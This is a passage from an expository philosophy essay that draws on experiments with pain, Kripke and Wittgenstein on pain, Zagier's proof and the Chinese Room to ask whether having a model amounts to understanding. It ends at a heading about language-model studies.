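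The account makes sense of patients who say that their pain feels like someone else's, but locating this model in the brain is harder. Gerrans gives a central role to the insula, a fold of the cortex that combines signals about the state of the body. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a person who still felt pain as unpleasant after losing much of the insula on both sides, along with much of two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. Gerrans can reply that the self-model is a pattern of activity across many regions rather than a part of the insula. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since damage to any one region will then be compatible with it.

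A more precise proposal treats pain as the result of an inference. Tabor, Thacker and colleagues (2017), in *Pain*, argue that the signals from a wound are noisy and incomplete, so the brain combines them with what it expects and with other clues to estimate how much danger the body is in. What the person feels reflects that estimate. The approach is Bayesian, meaning that it follows the rules of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted average:

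estimate = (wₑE + wₛS)/(wₑ + wₛ),

where E is the expected level of pain, S is the level that the nerve signals indicate by themselves, and wₑ and wₛ are their weights. Each weight is 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain that piece of information is. The more precise one counts for more.

Suppose the signals from a patient's arm indicate a pain of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A nurse has led the patient to expect a pain of 30, with the same uncertainty. The weights are equal, so the patient should feel a pain of 45. If the nurse is very convincing, so that the standard deviation of the expectation is only 5, the expectation has a weight of 1/25 = 0.04, against 0.01 for the signals, and the estimate is (0.04 × 30 + 0.01 × 60)/0.05 = 36. The table also shows what should happen if the nurse says 70 instead.

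| Uncertainty of the expectation (σ) | Patient expects 30 | Patient expects 70 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 68 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| 20 | 54 | 62 | 8 |

The Bayesian account predicts that the pain people feel will shift towards the pain they expect, and that it will shift further the more confident they are.

Plenty of evidence supports the first prediction. Tabor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lorimer Moseley and Arnoud Arntz touched people with something painfully cold while showing them a red or a blue light. It hurt more with the red light, and for some people twice as much. In another experiment, healthy volunteers thought a machine was stimulating their heads. The machine was doing nothing, but they reported pain, and more of it when the dial showed a higher setting. Likewise, a dummy pill can reduce pain because a patient who trusts it expects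 less pain.

Tabor and colleagues also use the idea to explain pain that outlasts an injury. A plaster cast hides a broken arm and prevents the patient from testing it. With so little new information, the brain may keep relying on an old estimate that the arm is in danger.

### Warm and cool bars that burn

The thermal grill is a good place to look for such inferences because it poses no threat to the skin. When someone lays a forearm across its alternating warm and cool strips, the arm often feels as if it is burning, even though none of the strips hurts by itself. Nothing is actually burning the arm, whereas the ruler that feels cold does draw heat from the hand quickly.

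Ehmsen, Nikolova and colleagues (2025), in *Thermosensory predictive coding underpins an illusion of pain*, tested whether this illusion depends on what people expect. They analysed results from 267 healthy people, who each completed 306 trials. A trial began with a high or a low tone, and the participant pressed a key to predict whether the next sensation would be cold or warm. A device then warmed or cooled strips of the forearm for ten seconds. The warm strips averaged about 39 °C and the cool ones about 20 °C. In 14 per cent of trials, the device warmed and cooled alternate strips at the same time to produce the illusion. After many trials, participants rated how cold, warm and burning the sensation was.

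For a while, a given tone would be followed by cold 82 per cent of the time. Then, without warning, the rate would change to 18 or 50 per cent. Participants therefore had to keep learning what the tones meant, and were sometimes fairly sure and sometimes not.

The researchers compared four mathematical models of learning to estimate how sure each person was on each trial. In the simplest, the Rescorla–Wagner model, people correct their beliefs by the same fraction of every error. If the fraction is a tenth, someone who gives cold a probability of 0.8 and then feels warmth will lower it to 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the model that fitted best, the hierarchical Gaussian filter, people correct their beliefs more when they are less certain what the tone means. This model includes uncertainty about whether the next sensation will be cold or warm, and uncertainty about how the tones are connected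 to the sensations.

The more confidently people expected cold, the colder and less warm the grill felt, as the weighted average predicts. How confidently they expected cold made no significant difference to the burning sensation, but the burning was stronger when they were unsure how the tones and sensations were connected.

A simple average doesn't explain this second result, because participants were choosing between cold and warm and didn't expect a burning sensation that could have shifted their ratings. Ehmsen and colleagues suggest that when the brain is uncertain about temperature, it is more likely to misread harmless signals as painful. This could be a sensible precaution, because mistaking a burn for warmth does more harm than the reverse, but then the brain must be taking account of potential harm as well as probability.

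The researchers fitted the four models to people's key presses, so the comparison shows which one best describes how people learned to predict cold and warmth. That model's estimates of uncertainty are related to how strong the burning is, but this doesn't show that the same learning process creates the burning.

### A mixed result for confidence

If the Bayesian account is right, a confident expectation of pain should affect the pain a person feels more than a vague one does. Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception*, tested this with 45 people. Before each stimulus, participants saw ten marks on a scale, which they believed were the ratings of ten earlier participants but which the researchers had made up. The marks averaged either 30 or 70, and they were either close together, which should produce a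 confident expectation, or spread out. The participant then felt painful heat of 47 or 48 °C, or saw a flickering checkerboard, and rated the heat's painfulness or the checkerboard's contrast.

For both pain and vision, the ratings moved towards the average of the marks. Marks that were close together shifted the ratings more for vision, as the account predicts, but this effect was not significant for pain. The estimate for pain was in the same direction and about two-thirds as large, and the researchers did not compare the two directly. So the experiment does not confirm the prediction for pain, but it does not show that pain is an exception either.

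Two other results fit less well. The marks were unrelated to the strength of the stimulus, so an ideal learner would have learned to ignore them over the 144 trials. Their influence declined but was still clear in the last block. People also reported more pain after marks that were more spread out, whatever their average, which recalls the burning on the thermal grill. But that effect was tiny, and it disappeared when the researchers did not correct for changes over time. An analysis of 70 earlier studies, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite, also found no overall effect of predictability on pain.

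In brain scans, a pattern of activity that tracks the strength of painful heat responded to the temperature but not to the marks. The marks affected only a pattern associated with later stages, when the brain evaluates the pain. They may therefore have changed how people judged the pain, or even just what they reported, rather than the earliest processing of the heat.

So it's fairly likely that felt pain depends partly on expectations, and expectations about danger are a modest kind of model. That doesn't mean people use this model to understand pain. It represents threats to the body and helps produce pain. People can't consult it, just as someone who sees a stick bend in water can't consult the part of the brain that makes the mistake. The weighted average would also work equally well for the contrast of a checkerboard, so it doesn't explain why only one of these estimates hurts.

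### People who have never felt pain

If understanding pain required having felt it, people born without the ability to feel it would not understand it. A few people have this condition, called congenital insensitivity to pain, and it is dangerous. Gerrans quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed anything was wrong. *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, who as a child once broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't let him have a snack before dinner. Paul finds it difficult to empathise with people in pain, and thinks pain is hard to understand without feeling it.

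Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) by comparing patients who had the condition with people who feel pain normally. *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives some of the details. The twelve patients didn't wince or pull away when the researchers pricked or pinched them, or touched them with something at 50 °C. The patients then rated how much various things would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and judged people's pain from their facial expressions. They also watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, in which the injured person's face and voice gave no clue to their pain.

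| What people judged | Patients compared with other people |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | No difference |
| Facial expressions of pain | Very similar |
| Accidents with no sign of how the person felt | Lower and more variable ratings, and less distress at watching |

The patients could have answered the questions about dentists and mosquitoes from what they had heard other people say. The clips were harder because each showed a new accident, and watching someone land on their back isn't enough to tell how much it hurts. Most people may well imagine the fall happening to themselves and judge by their own reaction. The patients had to work it out some other way, and they tended to underestimate the pain.

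Among patients who don't feel pain normally, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher. People who feel pain normally showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that one doesn't need a normal experience of pain to recognise it in others and empathise with them, though people without it may greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional clues.

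In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched injuries and pained faces. Two regions that usually become active when people are in pain became active in both groups, according to Jarrett's *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009). The patients had no memories of pain from which to simulate it, so the researchers proposed that these regions respond to how upsetting a sight is. The patients with more empathy also showed more activity in regions that people use to take another person's point of view. According to the University of Reading's *Meaning of brain scans for 'pain' called into question* (2016), a later study found that people who cannot feel pain also show the brain activity that scientists had taken for a sign of it. Such scans are therefore poor evidence of whether someone is simulating pain.

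The studies count against the claim that experience is necessary for any understanding of pain. The patients knew what causes pain, how much of it to expect from familiar injuries, and how people in pain look. A model-based account can treat the patients as having an incomplete model of pain, and an ability-based account can treat them as having most of the relevant abilities but being worse at judging unfamiliar accidents. Neither account has to add felt experience as a separate requirement to explain the results.

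The patients may also have had more relevant experience than the name of their condition implies. They had presumably known fear, disappointment and grief, which are unpleasant too, and Danziger's team thought they might draw on such feelings to empathise. *tension type headache as unique pain (2009)* summarises the case of a patient with the condition whose only pain was a headache after a bereavement. Danziger's patients are therefore evidence about people who lack bodily pain, not about a being that has never suffered at all.

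People with ordinary experience of pain may have a model of it in the strong sense, which they run by imagining being hurt. The philosopher Jennifer Radden doubts that anyone can imagine how pain feels, because there is no difference between pain and the appearance of pain, so an imagined pain that felt like pain would be a real one. *Explaining impossible and possible imaginings of pain* (Noordhof, 2021) argues that this rules out only the most basic way of imagining one's own pain. Even if Radden is right, a model of pain doesn't have to hurt to be useful, just as Kelvin's tide predictor didn't have to contain water. Someone watching the gymnast only needs to work out that the fall was very painful.

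### Kripke on heat and pain

Saul Kripke's argument in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) centres on the idea that a person is in pain if and only if they feel pain. He was responding to the many philosophers who had claimed that pain is a state of the brain or nerves, just as heat is the motion of molecules. Their standard example was the stimulation of C-fibres, which are nerve fibres involved in pain, but his argument would be the same for any other physical state.

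Kripke first argues that if heat is molecular motion, it could not have been anything else. Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals and might not have been, but only because "the inventor of bifocals" is a description that somebody else could have fitted. "Heat" and "molecular motion" are more like two names for one thing, and a thing can't exist without itself. The same must be true of "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" if they name one thing. The argument then goes as follows:

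1. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could exist without the other.
2. It seems possible for C-fibres to be active in a creature that feels no pain.
3. It also seems possible for molecules to move without there being heat, but we can explain this as a confusion. What is really possible is that molecules move without anyone *feeling* heat.
4. We can't explain the case of pain in the same way, because C-fibre activity that nobody felt as pain would not be pain.
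5. So unless there is some other way to explain the impression away, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

Kripke illustrates the difference by imagining what God would have to create. To make heat, God would only have to set molecules moving, and a fire would be hot even if no animals existed to feel it. To make pain, it seems that God would have to create C-fibres and also make creatures feel the fibres' activity as pain, rather than as a tickle or as nothing. Kripke thinks this counts heavily against the usual forms of materialism, though he doesn't regard it as a proof, since someone may find another explanation.

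*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* maintains that the cases of heat and pain are analogous, and that unclear formulations in Kripke's argument hide this. Reuter and Sytsma (2018), in *Unfelt pain*, question whether pain has to be felt. Philosophers have mostly defended the view that it does by appealing to common sense, so Reuter and Sytsma ran 17 studies with more than 1,600 English speakers, asking about cases that included injured soldiers who say they feel nothing. Most people accepted that pain can go unfelt. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively suggest that people think of a pain as something in the injured part of the body, which its owner may or may not notice.

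That finding weakens the appeal to common sense, though *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* notes that other experiments have challenged the bodily interpretation. Even if "pain" names a disturbance in a leg, Kripke could restate his argument in terms of the feeling of pain, which still could not exist without someone feeling it.

Asymbolia is a more awkward case, because Kripke assumes that we recognise pain by a single immediate quality. Patients with asymbolia report a pain that doesn't bother them, so their experience is like ordinary pain in one respect and unlike it in another. Duval and Klein (2025) discuss the idea that "pain" refers to a cluster of properties that usually occur together. If it does, there may be no one quality that makes something a pain.

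If Kripke is right, a physicist with no sense of temperature could understand heat perfectly well, since the feeling of warmth is only how most people notice it. Pain would be different, because a model might correctly represent the nerves, the withdrawal, the crying and everything else that causes pain or results from it, and still apply equally to a creature that felt nothing. This would be a reason to reject the claim that a good enough model is sufficient for understanding, at least when the model represents only causes and effects.

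But Kripke's argument is about what pain is. To reach a conclusion about understanding, one would have to add that nobody understands pain without grasping how it feels. Danziger's patients know that pain is an unpleasant feeling, so they know that a model of nerves and muscles leaves something out. The two sides disagree about whether these patients fail to understand pain or understand it without having felt it.

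### The beetle in the box

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues against the idea that each of us learns what pain is by attending to our own, an idea that Kripke's argument makes tempting. He imagines a group of people who each have a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and they all say they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. Each box might contain something different, or something that keeps changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, that use could not depend on the thing in the box, which Wittgenstein says "cancels out, whatever it is".

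Wittgenstein concludes only that if we think of "pain" as a label for a private inner object, the object is irrelevant to what the word means. He therefore rejects that view of the word, but he doesn't deny that people have pains. When an imagined critic objects that there must be a difference between someone who cries out in pain and someone who only behaves that way, Wittgenstein replies that no difference could be greater.

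The alternative picture starts with how children learn the word "pain". When a child falls over and cries, adults comfort the child and teach the words "it hurts", which gradually replace some of the crying. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein asks what would happen if people showed no outward signs of pain, and considers the answer that nobody could teach a child the word. Someone might still try to name a sensation privately by concentrating on it and writing "S" in a diary whenever it came back. But the writer would have nothing to check the entries against, so whatever seemed right to them would be right, and Wittgenstein thinks we could not then talk about "right" at all.

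Critics answer that memory can serve as a check, even if it is sometimes mistaken. Wittgenstein's argument is stronger for the public word "pain" than for the private diary of sensations, because we judge whether people understand that word by how they use it. If a nurse always used it correctly, we would not conclude that the nurse had misunderstood it because the nurse's own pain felt unusual.

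This counts against the view that understanding "pain" consists in having a private sample to compare other pains with, but not against other kinds of model. People can compare their beliefs about what causes pain, what relieves it and how people in pain behave, and correct those that turn out to be wrong. On an ability-based account, these beliefs are one means of using the word well, while on a model-based account they are the understanding itself.

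People born without pain have learned nearly all of this use. They can say which injuries hurt, recognise a pained face and offer sympathy. But they have not learned to say "it hurts" in place of crying out, because they had no cries of pain to replace. On Wittgenstein's account, the use of the word begins with that replacement. So even someone who rejects private specimens can agree with Paul that there is something about pain he has not mastered.

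The patient who had a single headache after a bereavement would be an interesting test of two views. If understanding pain requires feeling it, the headache should have greatly improved the patient's understanding. On an ability-based account, it did so only if the patient could then do something new, such as judge more accurately how much it hurts to fall from a horizontal bar.

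## Can something have a correct model and still not understand?

Kripke's argument suggests that a model of the causes and effects of pain could be correct and still leave out how pain feels. Models can also seem to leave something out in cases that don't involve feelings. In *Beyond World Models*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi discuss three: a computer built from dominoes, a proof about prime numbers, and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. They take a world model to be an inner representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that in each case someone could have an accurate model of this kind and still not understand.

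### Why one domino stays up

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a computer made of dominoes in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so a row can carry one signal after another. The rows split, join and run in loops, and with the right layout and timing they can run a program. Hofstadter's example tests whether a number is prime, meaning that it is greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input row and tips over the first. Loops in the network then test for division by 2, 3, 5 and so on. A signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch if one of these numbers divides 641, or down another called the prime stretch if none does.

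Suppose an onlooker asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. Someone with a complete record of the dominoes can answer that its neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour's neighbour, and so on back, because nothing the first domino set off ever reached it. This is true, but it is more helpful to say that 641 is prime. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of the book in Physics World, accepts this argument and calls it arbitrary to treat explanations in terms of tiny parts as more fundamental, but objects that Hofstadter later disowns it.

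A record of a single run is not much of a model, but a simulator of the whole network is a model in the strong sense. Someone who has one can run it to find out what would happen with 640 or 643 dominoes. They can also find out what would happen if somebody glued a domino to the floor, which we can't learn from the fact that 641 is prime. But they can't learn from the simulator that a computer made of water pipes would give the same result for the same reason. Someone who knows about primes can see this, and can predict the result for 641 without simulating any dominoes. They only need to try dividing 641 by the nine primes up to 23, because if 641 weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no bigger than its square root, which is about 25.3.

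The simulator may be enough for understanding how the dominoes knock one another over, but not for understanding the network as a test for primes. It contains a model of the primes in the weak sense, since an observer could run it for every number from 2 to 100 and list those that leave the divisor stretch standing. A user who never noticed what these numbers have in common would be like LOOK-UP, whose table contains a law of falling that LOOK-UP can't apply.

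### Checking a proof and understanding it

In *Science and Method*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means only checking that every step follows the rules. He thought that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world-model of a proof would treat each stage as a state and each step as a change from one state to the next. It could confirm that the conclusion follows, but it would not show why someone would choose those steps.

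Their main example is a proof that Don Zagier published in 1990, which is a single sentence long. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when we divide it by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 3² + 2² and 41 = 5² + 4². In a longer form, the proof goes like this:

1. Let p be a prime of this kind. List all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p.
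2. Change each triple by the following rule.
   - If x < y − z, replace it with (x + 2z, z, y − x − z).
   - If y − z < x < 2y, replace it with (2y − x, y, x − y + z).
   - If x > 2y, replace it with (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The new triple is always on the list, and applying the rule again brings back the old one. So the rule sorts the triples into pairs, except for (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), the only triple it leaves unchanged. The list therefore contains an odd number of triples. Swapping y and z instead also sorts the triples into pairs, apart from any in which y = z. Since the number of triples is odd, at least one must have y = z. For that triple, p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares.

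The table shows how this works when p is 13.

| Triple | After the rule in step 2 | After swapping y and z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

The swap leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, so 13 = 3² + (2 × 1)².

Anyone who knows some algebra can check these steps, but the rule in step 2 seems arbitrary. According to Gupta and Pruthi, many mathematicians find the proof easy to verify but hard to understand. They cite the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of what people who understand a proof can do, such as pick out the key steps, explain why a step is natural, and give an overview. Someone who understands Zagier's proof might say that it counts one list in two ways, and that the key is step 3, which makes the number of triples odd. A person could check every line without being able to say this.

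A picture makes the rule less mysterious. It shows a square with sides of length x and a rectangle attached to each side, like the sails of a windmill. Each rectangle measures y along the square's side and z outwards, so the whole shape has area x² + 4yz, which is p. We can usually divide the same outline into a square and four equal rectangles in one other way, and the rule switches between the two divisions. The exception is a cross whose arms are as wide as the square in the middle, which corresponds to the triple that the rule leaves unchanged.

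Someone who learns this picture understands the proof better and seems to have gained a better model of it. So the example supports Poincaré's distinction between checking a proof and understanding it, but it doesn't show that understanding a proof is different from having a model of it.

### The problem that Bohr's atom solved

In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can circle the nucleus of an atom only in certain orbits. When an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one, the atom gives out light with a frequency ν, where

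hν = E(outer) − E(inner).

Here h is Planck's constant and E is the energy of an orbit. In hydrogen, the nth orbit has an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second therefore releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts, which we see as red light. A jump from the fourth to the second releases 2.55 electronvolts, which we see as blue-green light.

Someone could learn to picture these jumps and still wonder why anyone would think that electrons keep to fixed orbits. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in *Objective Knowledge* that such a person doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem. A heated gas gives out light at a few sharp frequencies, called spectral lines, but according to classical physics, orbiting electrons should give out a continuous range of frequencies. Bohr restricted the orbits to explain the lines.

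This case is weaker than the other two. Almost by definition, people who haven't heard of a problem don't understand a theory as the solution to it. A student who can calculate the colour of the red line from the orbits seems to understand something about the theory, even without knowing why Bohr proposed it. The orbits are also not a correct model of the atom, since physicists no longer think that electrons travel in them. At best, the student has a correct model of what Bohr's theory says. That model doesn't include the difficulties physicists faced in 1913, so we shouldn't expect it to help anyone understand them.

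### Could a richer model supply what is missing?

The obvious reply is that models can include more than objects and their movements. A defender could add the fact that 641 is prime to the model of the dominoes, the purpose of each step to the model of the proof, and the spectral lines to the model of Bohr's theory. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a model can include anything, no failure to understand could count against the view, because its defenders could always say that the model needed another part. The reply also seems circular to them, because it amounts to saying that a model gives understanding once we have put the understanding into it.

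Their complaint about testability is fair if defenders add the missing part only after each failure, but defenders don't have to do that. Dellsén's 2018 definition already covered dependence that isn't causal. Whether the domino falls depends on whether the number is prime, so by that definition a model that leaves this out is incomplete. The definition also covers the proof, because the theorem depends on the number of triples being odd, and that depends on the rule leaving only one triple unchanged.

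Claims about particular systems are also testable. Suppose a neural network predicts which dominoes will fall, and someone claims that it does this by working out whether the number is prime. If altering the inner states that distinguish primes from other numbers did not change the prediction for the divisor stretch, that would be evidence against the claim. The general claim that some model underlies every case of understanding is harder to refute. The claim that every disease has a cause is equally hard to refute, but it has been useful to doctors.

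The circularity charge is more serious. If "model" just means whatever inner structure understanding needs, then the claim that understanding needs a model is trivial. Defenders can avoid this only by saying in advance what may go into a model, as Dellsén does. Even then, having the right content in the model may not be enough. Suppose we attach the label "prime" to the run with 641 dominoes. A system that can only repeat the label understands no more than a student who has memorised the answer. It must also be able to use the idea, for instance to work out what will happen with 643 dominoes.

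The dominoes are a good counterexample to the sufficiency thesis if models contain only objects, their states and the rules for how those states change. If models can also include abstract relations, the three cases don't refute the thesis, but what it takes to use a model becomes a more important question.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however good, is enough for understanding. He started from a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained a representation of what people know about restaurants,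 so it had something like a small world-model.

Searle imagines being locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. Searle knows no Chinese and can recognise the characters only by their shapes. The rules specify which shapes to send out in response to which others. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the shapes that come out answers. Eventually these answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

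1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese.
3. So no program is enough for understanding Chinese.

Unlike Block's look-up machine, the room doesn't need an impossibly long list of answers. The rules could be compact, and they could include as detailed a model of restaurants as anyone likes.

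According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that one person could memorise all of this and do the work outdoors. The person would then contain the entire system, but still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person must understand it too. Jack Copeland denies this, pointing out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, even though we may not be able to solve them ourselves. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs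 to a mind other than Searle's, even if both minds depend on the same brain.

Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and that the argument was about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. By the same reasoning, he says, a stomach might understand things, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

The systems reply seems to show that Searle's argument is not a proof, because his ignorance of Chinese is compatible with there being understanding somewhere else in the system. But the reply gives no reason to think that such understanding exists. A model-based account can at least explain why the room is a better candidate for understanding than a stomach is. The script corresponds to what happens in restaurants and affects the answers about them, while nothing in digestion plays a similar role.

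The robot reply accepts that shuffling symbols in a closed room is not enough for understanding. People usually know what hamburgers are because they have seen or eaten them. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would have causes and effects in the world, much as a desert ant's home vector does. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the person inside wouldn't know where they came from. But no single nerve cell knows that its signals come from the eyes. Cole imagines that each cell in his own brain is conscious of what it is doing. The cells would doubt that together they understand English, and they would be wrong.

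Searle is right that anyone who gives the robot reply concedes something. If the robot understands hamburgers and the closed room doesn't, then neither the program nor the model it contains is enough by itself, and the connections between the model and the world matter too. Freeborn's definition includes such connections, called bridge principles.

Searle accepts that a machine could understand, since he counts brains as machines. Some critics said that engineers would one day build devices with whatever powers brains have. Searle objected only that this redefines AI as anything that artificially produces cognition, which leaves no precise claim to test. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar complaint about richer models.

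### A law that its owner misapplies

Searle follows the rules perfectly without knowing what they are about. The imagined person in Chen and colleagues, whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, has a different problem, which is misapplying it. The law is

F = GMm/r²,

where F is the force between two masses M and m, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. The Earth's surface is about 6,370 kilometres from its centre, and the International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres higher. Gravity at the station is therefore (6,370/6,770)² ≈ 0.89 times as strong as on the ground. Suppose that the person nevertheless says that astronauts float because there is no gravity up there.

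On Yildirim and Paul's definition, a world-model must affect behaviour. If the encoded law has no effect on what the person thinks or does, then it isn't a world-model, and the case isn't a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis. But Chen and colleagues ask whether this requirement includes part of an ability-based account. A defender of the thesis who relies on it is no longer saying that inner structure alone is enough for understanding.

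The case is a better counterexample if the law affects the person's behaviour, but in the wrong way. Someone might recall the formula but use the height above the ground instead of the distance from the Earth's centre. The model is correct, but the person lacks the skill to apply it. If they always made the same mistake, though, we could also say that their brain encodes a different law, just as Wittgenstein's pupil may have mastered a different rule from "add 2".

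### Models that one can use

Hybrid accounts deal with this case by requiring both a representation and the ability to use it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has developed two of them. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld 2013) sets out the earlier one, on which to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation takes place in the mind, so an astronomer can understand a star without being able to move it. Someone who understands a proof, for instance, could correct small mistakes in it or adapt it to a slightly different problem.

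In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding means having a short representation from which one can work out the rest. One person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. They also need some idea of which information is relevant. What counts as useful depends on the context. In a logic class, for example, being able to list the textbook's fonts doesn't count.

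Wilkenfeld tells a true story about a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof to save time in an exam. The proof showed that a system of logic is sound, meaning roughly that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, they would have lost the rest. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and rebuilds the details when needed. Wilkenfeld compares the student to a logician in Searle's Chinese Room.

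The story also shows why Wilkenfeld prefers the later account. The student could have prepared for mistakes by memorising a long procedure for correcting them, and so manipulated the representation usefully without understanding the proof. Conversely, a careful logician with no interest in other systems might understand the proof without being able to adapt it to them. Wilkenfeld adds that we might one day measure compression, which would let us compare how well people understand something.

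Compression explains most of the earlier cases. Someone who knows what the domino computer is for can predict its results from one short fact about each number, while someone with only the simulator must track every domino. The person who misapplies Newton's law has a short representation but can't generate the right information from it.

Zagier's proof can be extremely short and still hard to understand because what matters is how much someone has to remember, not the length of the printed proof. Someone who has only checked the proof has to memorise the strange rule in step 2, whereas someone who knows the windmill picture can reconstruct it. The picture makes the explanation longer but reduces what they have to remember.

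The Chinese Room is a harder case for the account. If the rules are compact, a person who has memorised them can generate an enormous number of correct answers from a small representation. Wilkenfeld could reply that the answers aren't useful information about hamburgers to somebody who doesn't know that's what they are about. That seems right, but the reply takes for granted an understanding of what the symbols mean, which is what Searle wanted an account to explain.

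The account also seems to imply that people with excellent memories understand less, because they have no need to compress anything. Wilkenfeld answers that people can store the same information in both forms. Someone who knows the multiplication table by heart can also work it out by repeated addition, and understands multiplication because of the second ability. Another problem is that a computer might shorten a proof by exploiting patterns in its symbols that have nothing to do with the proof's reasoning. Wilkenfeld excludes this by counting only compression that people can use. This is reasonable for an account of human understanding, but makes it less helpful for deciding whether anything else understands.

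Philosophers who agree that a usable representation is important still disagree about whether it must be accurate. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as separate standards, so a state of understanding can do well on one and badly on the other. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues that accuracy isn't required as long as people can manipulate the representation to serve their interests. Hubert and Malfatti, in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, list an accurate representation as one of five conditions for understanding something as fully as possible.

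### Does it follow that models and understanding are unrelated?

One could combine these cases with earlier ones to argue that models and understanding have nothing to do with each other:

1. Some people have a model of something and don't understand it, like the person who misapplies Newton's law.
2. Some people understand something without having a model of it, like the fielder who catches balls by Chapman's rule.
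3. So having a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.
4. So models and understanding are unrelated.

The third step follows from the first two, provided that "model" and "understand" mean the same thing throughout. LOOK-UP shows at most that a model in the weak sense isn't sufficient for understanding, and the fielder shows at most that a model in the strong sense isn't necessary. Together they leave open whether weak models are necessary and whether strong ones are sufficient. To establish the third step, we need one case against sufficiency and one against necessity, both using the same sense of "model". The person who misapplies Newton's law may be a suitable case to pair with the fielder, if that person can run a model of gravity but keeps giving it the wrong distances.

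The fourth step doesn't follow in any case. Suppose that a teacher tests 100 students on thermostats, with these results.

| | Understand thermostats | Don't understand them |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model | 45 | 5 |
| Have no model | 10 | 40 |

Five of these imaginary students have a model but don't understand thermostats, and ten understand them without a model. But 90 per cent of the students with a model understand thermostats, compared with 20 per cent of those without one. If models and understanding were unrelated, the two percentages would be about the same.

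Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the models produce the understanding, since good teaching might produce both. But the counterexamples don't rule this out. A match can explain why a fire started, although some fires start without matches and some matches go out in the rain. When a match goes out, something else may have been missing, such as dry wood. Similarly, the person who misapplies Newton's law may lack only the skill to use it. If practice with the formula provided that skill, the model would help explain why the person now understood gravity.

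Searle comes close to claiming that programs are unrelated to understanding. He concludes from the Chinese Room that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He then says that nobody has given any reason to think that programs are necessary for it or even contribute to it, though he admits that this doesn't prove that they don't. So he leaves it to others to provide evidence of a connection. Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that models and understanding are unrelated either, and they regard world-models as an advance on surface correlations.

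To show that understanding is unrelated to having an internal model, we would have to find that understanding is about as common without a model as with one, and that giving people a better model or disrupting the one they have doesn't change how well they understand.

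## What have studies of language models shown about world-models and understanding?

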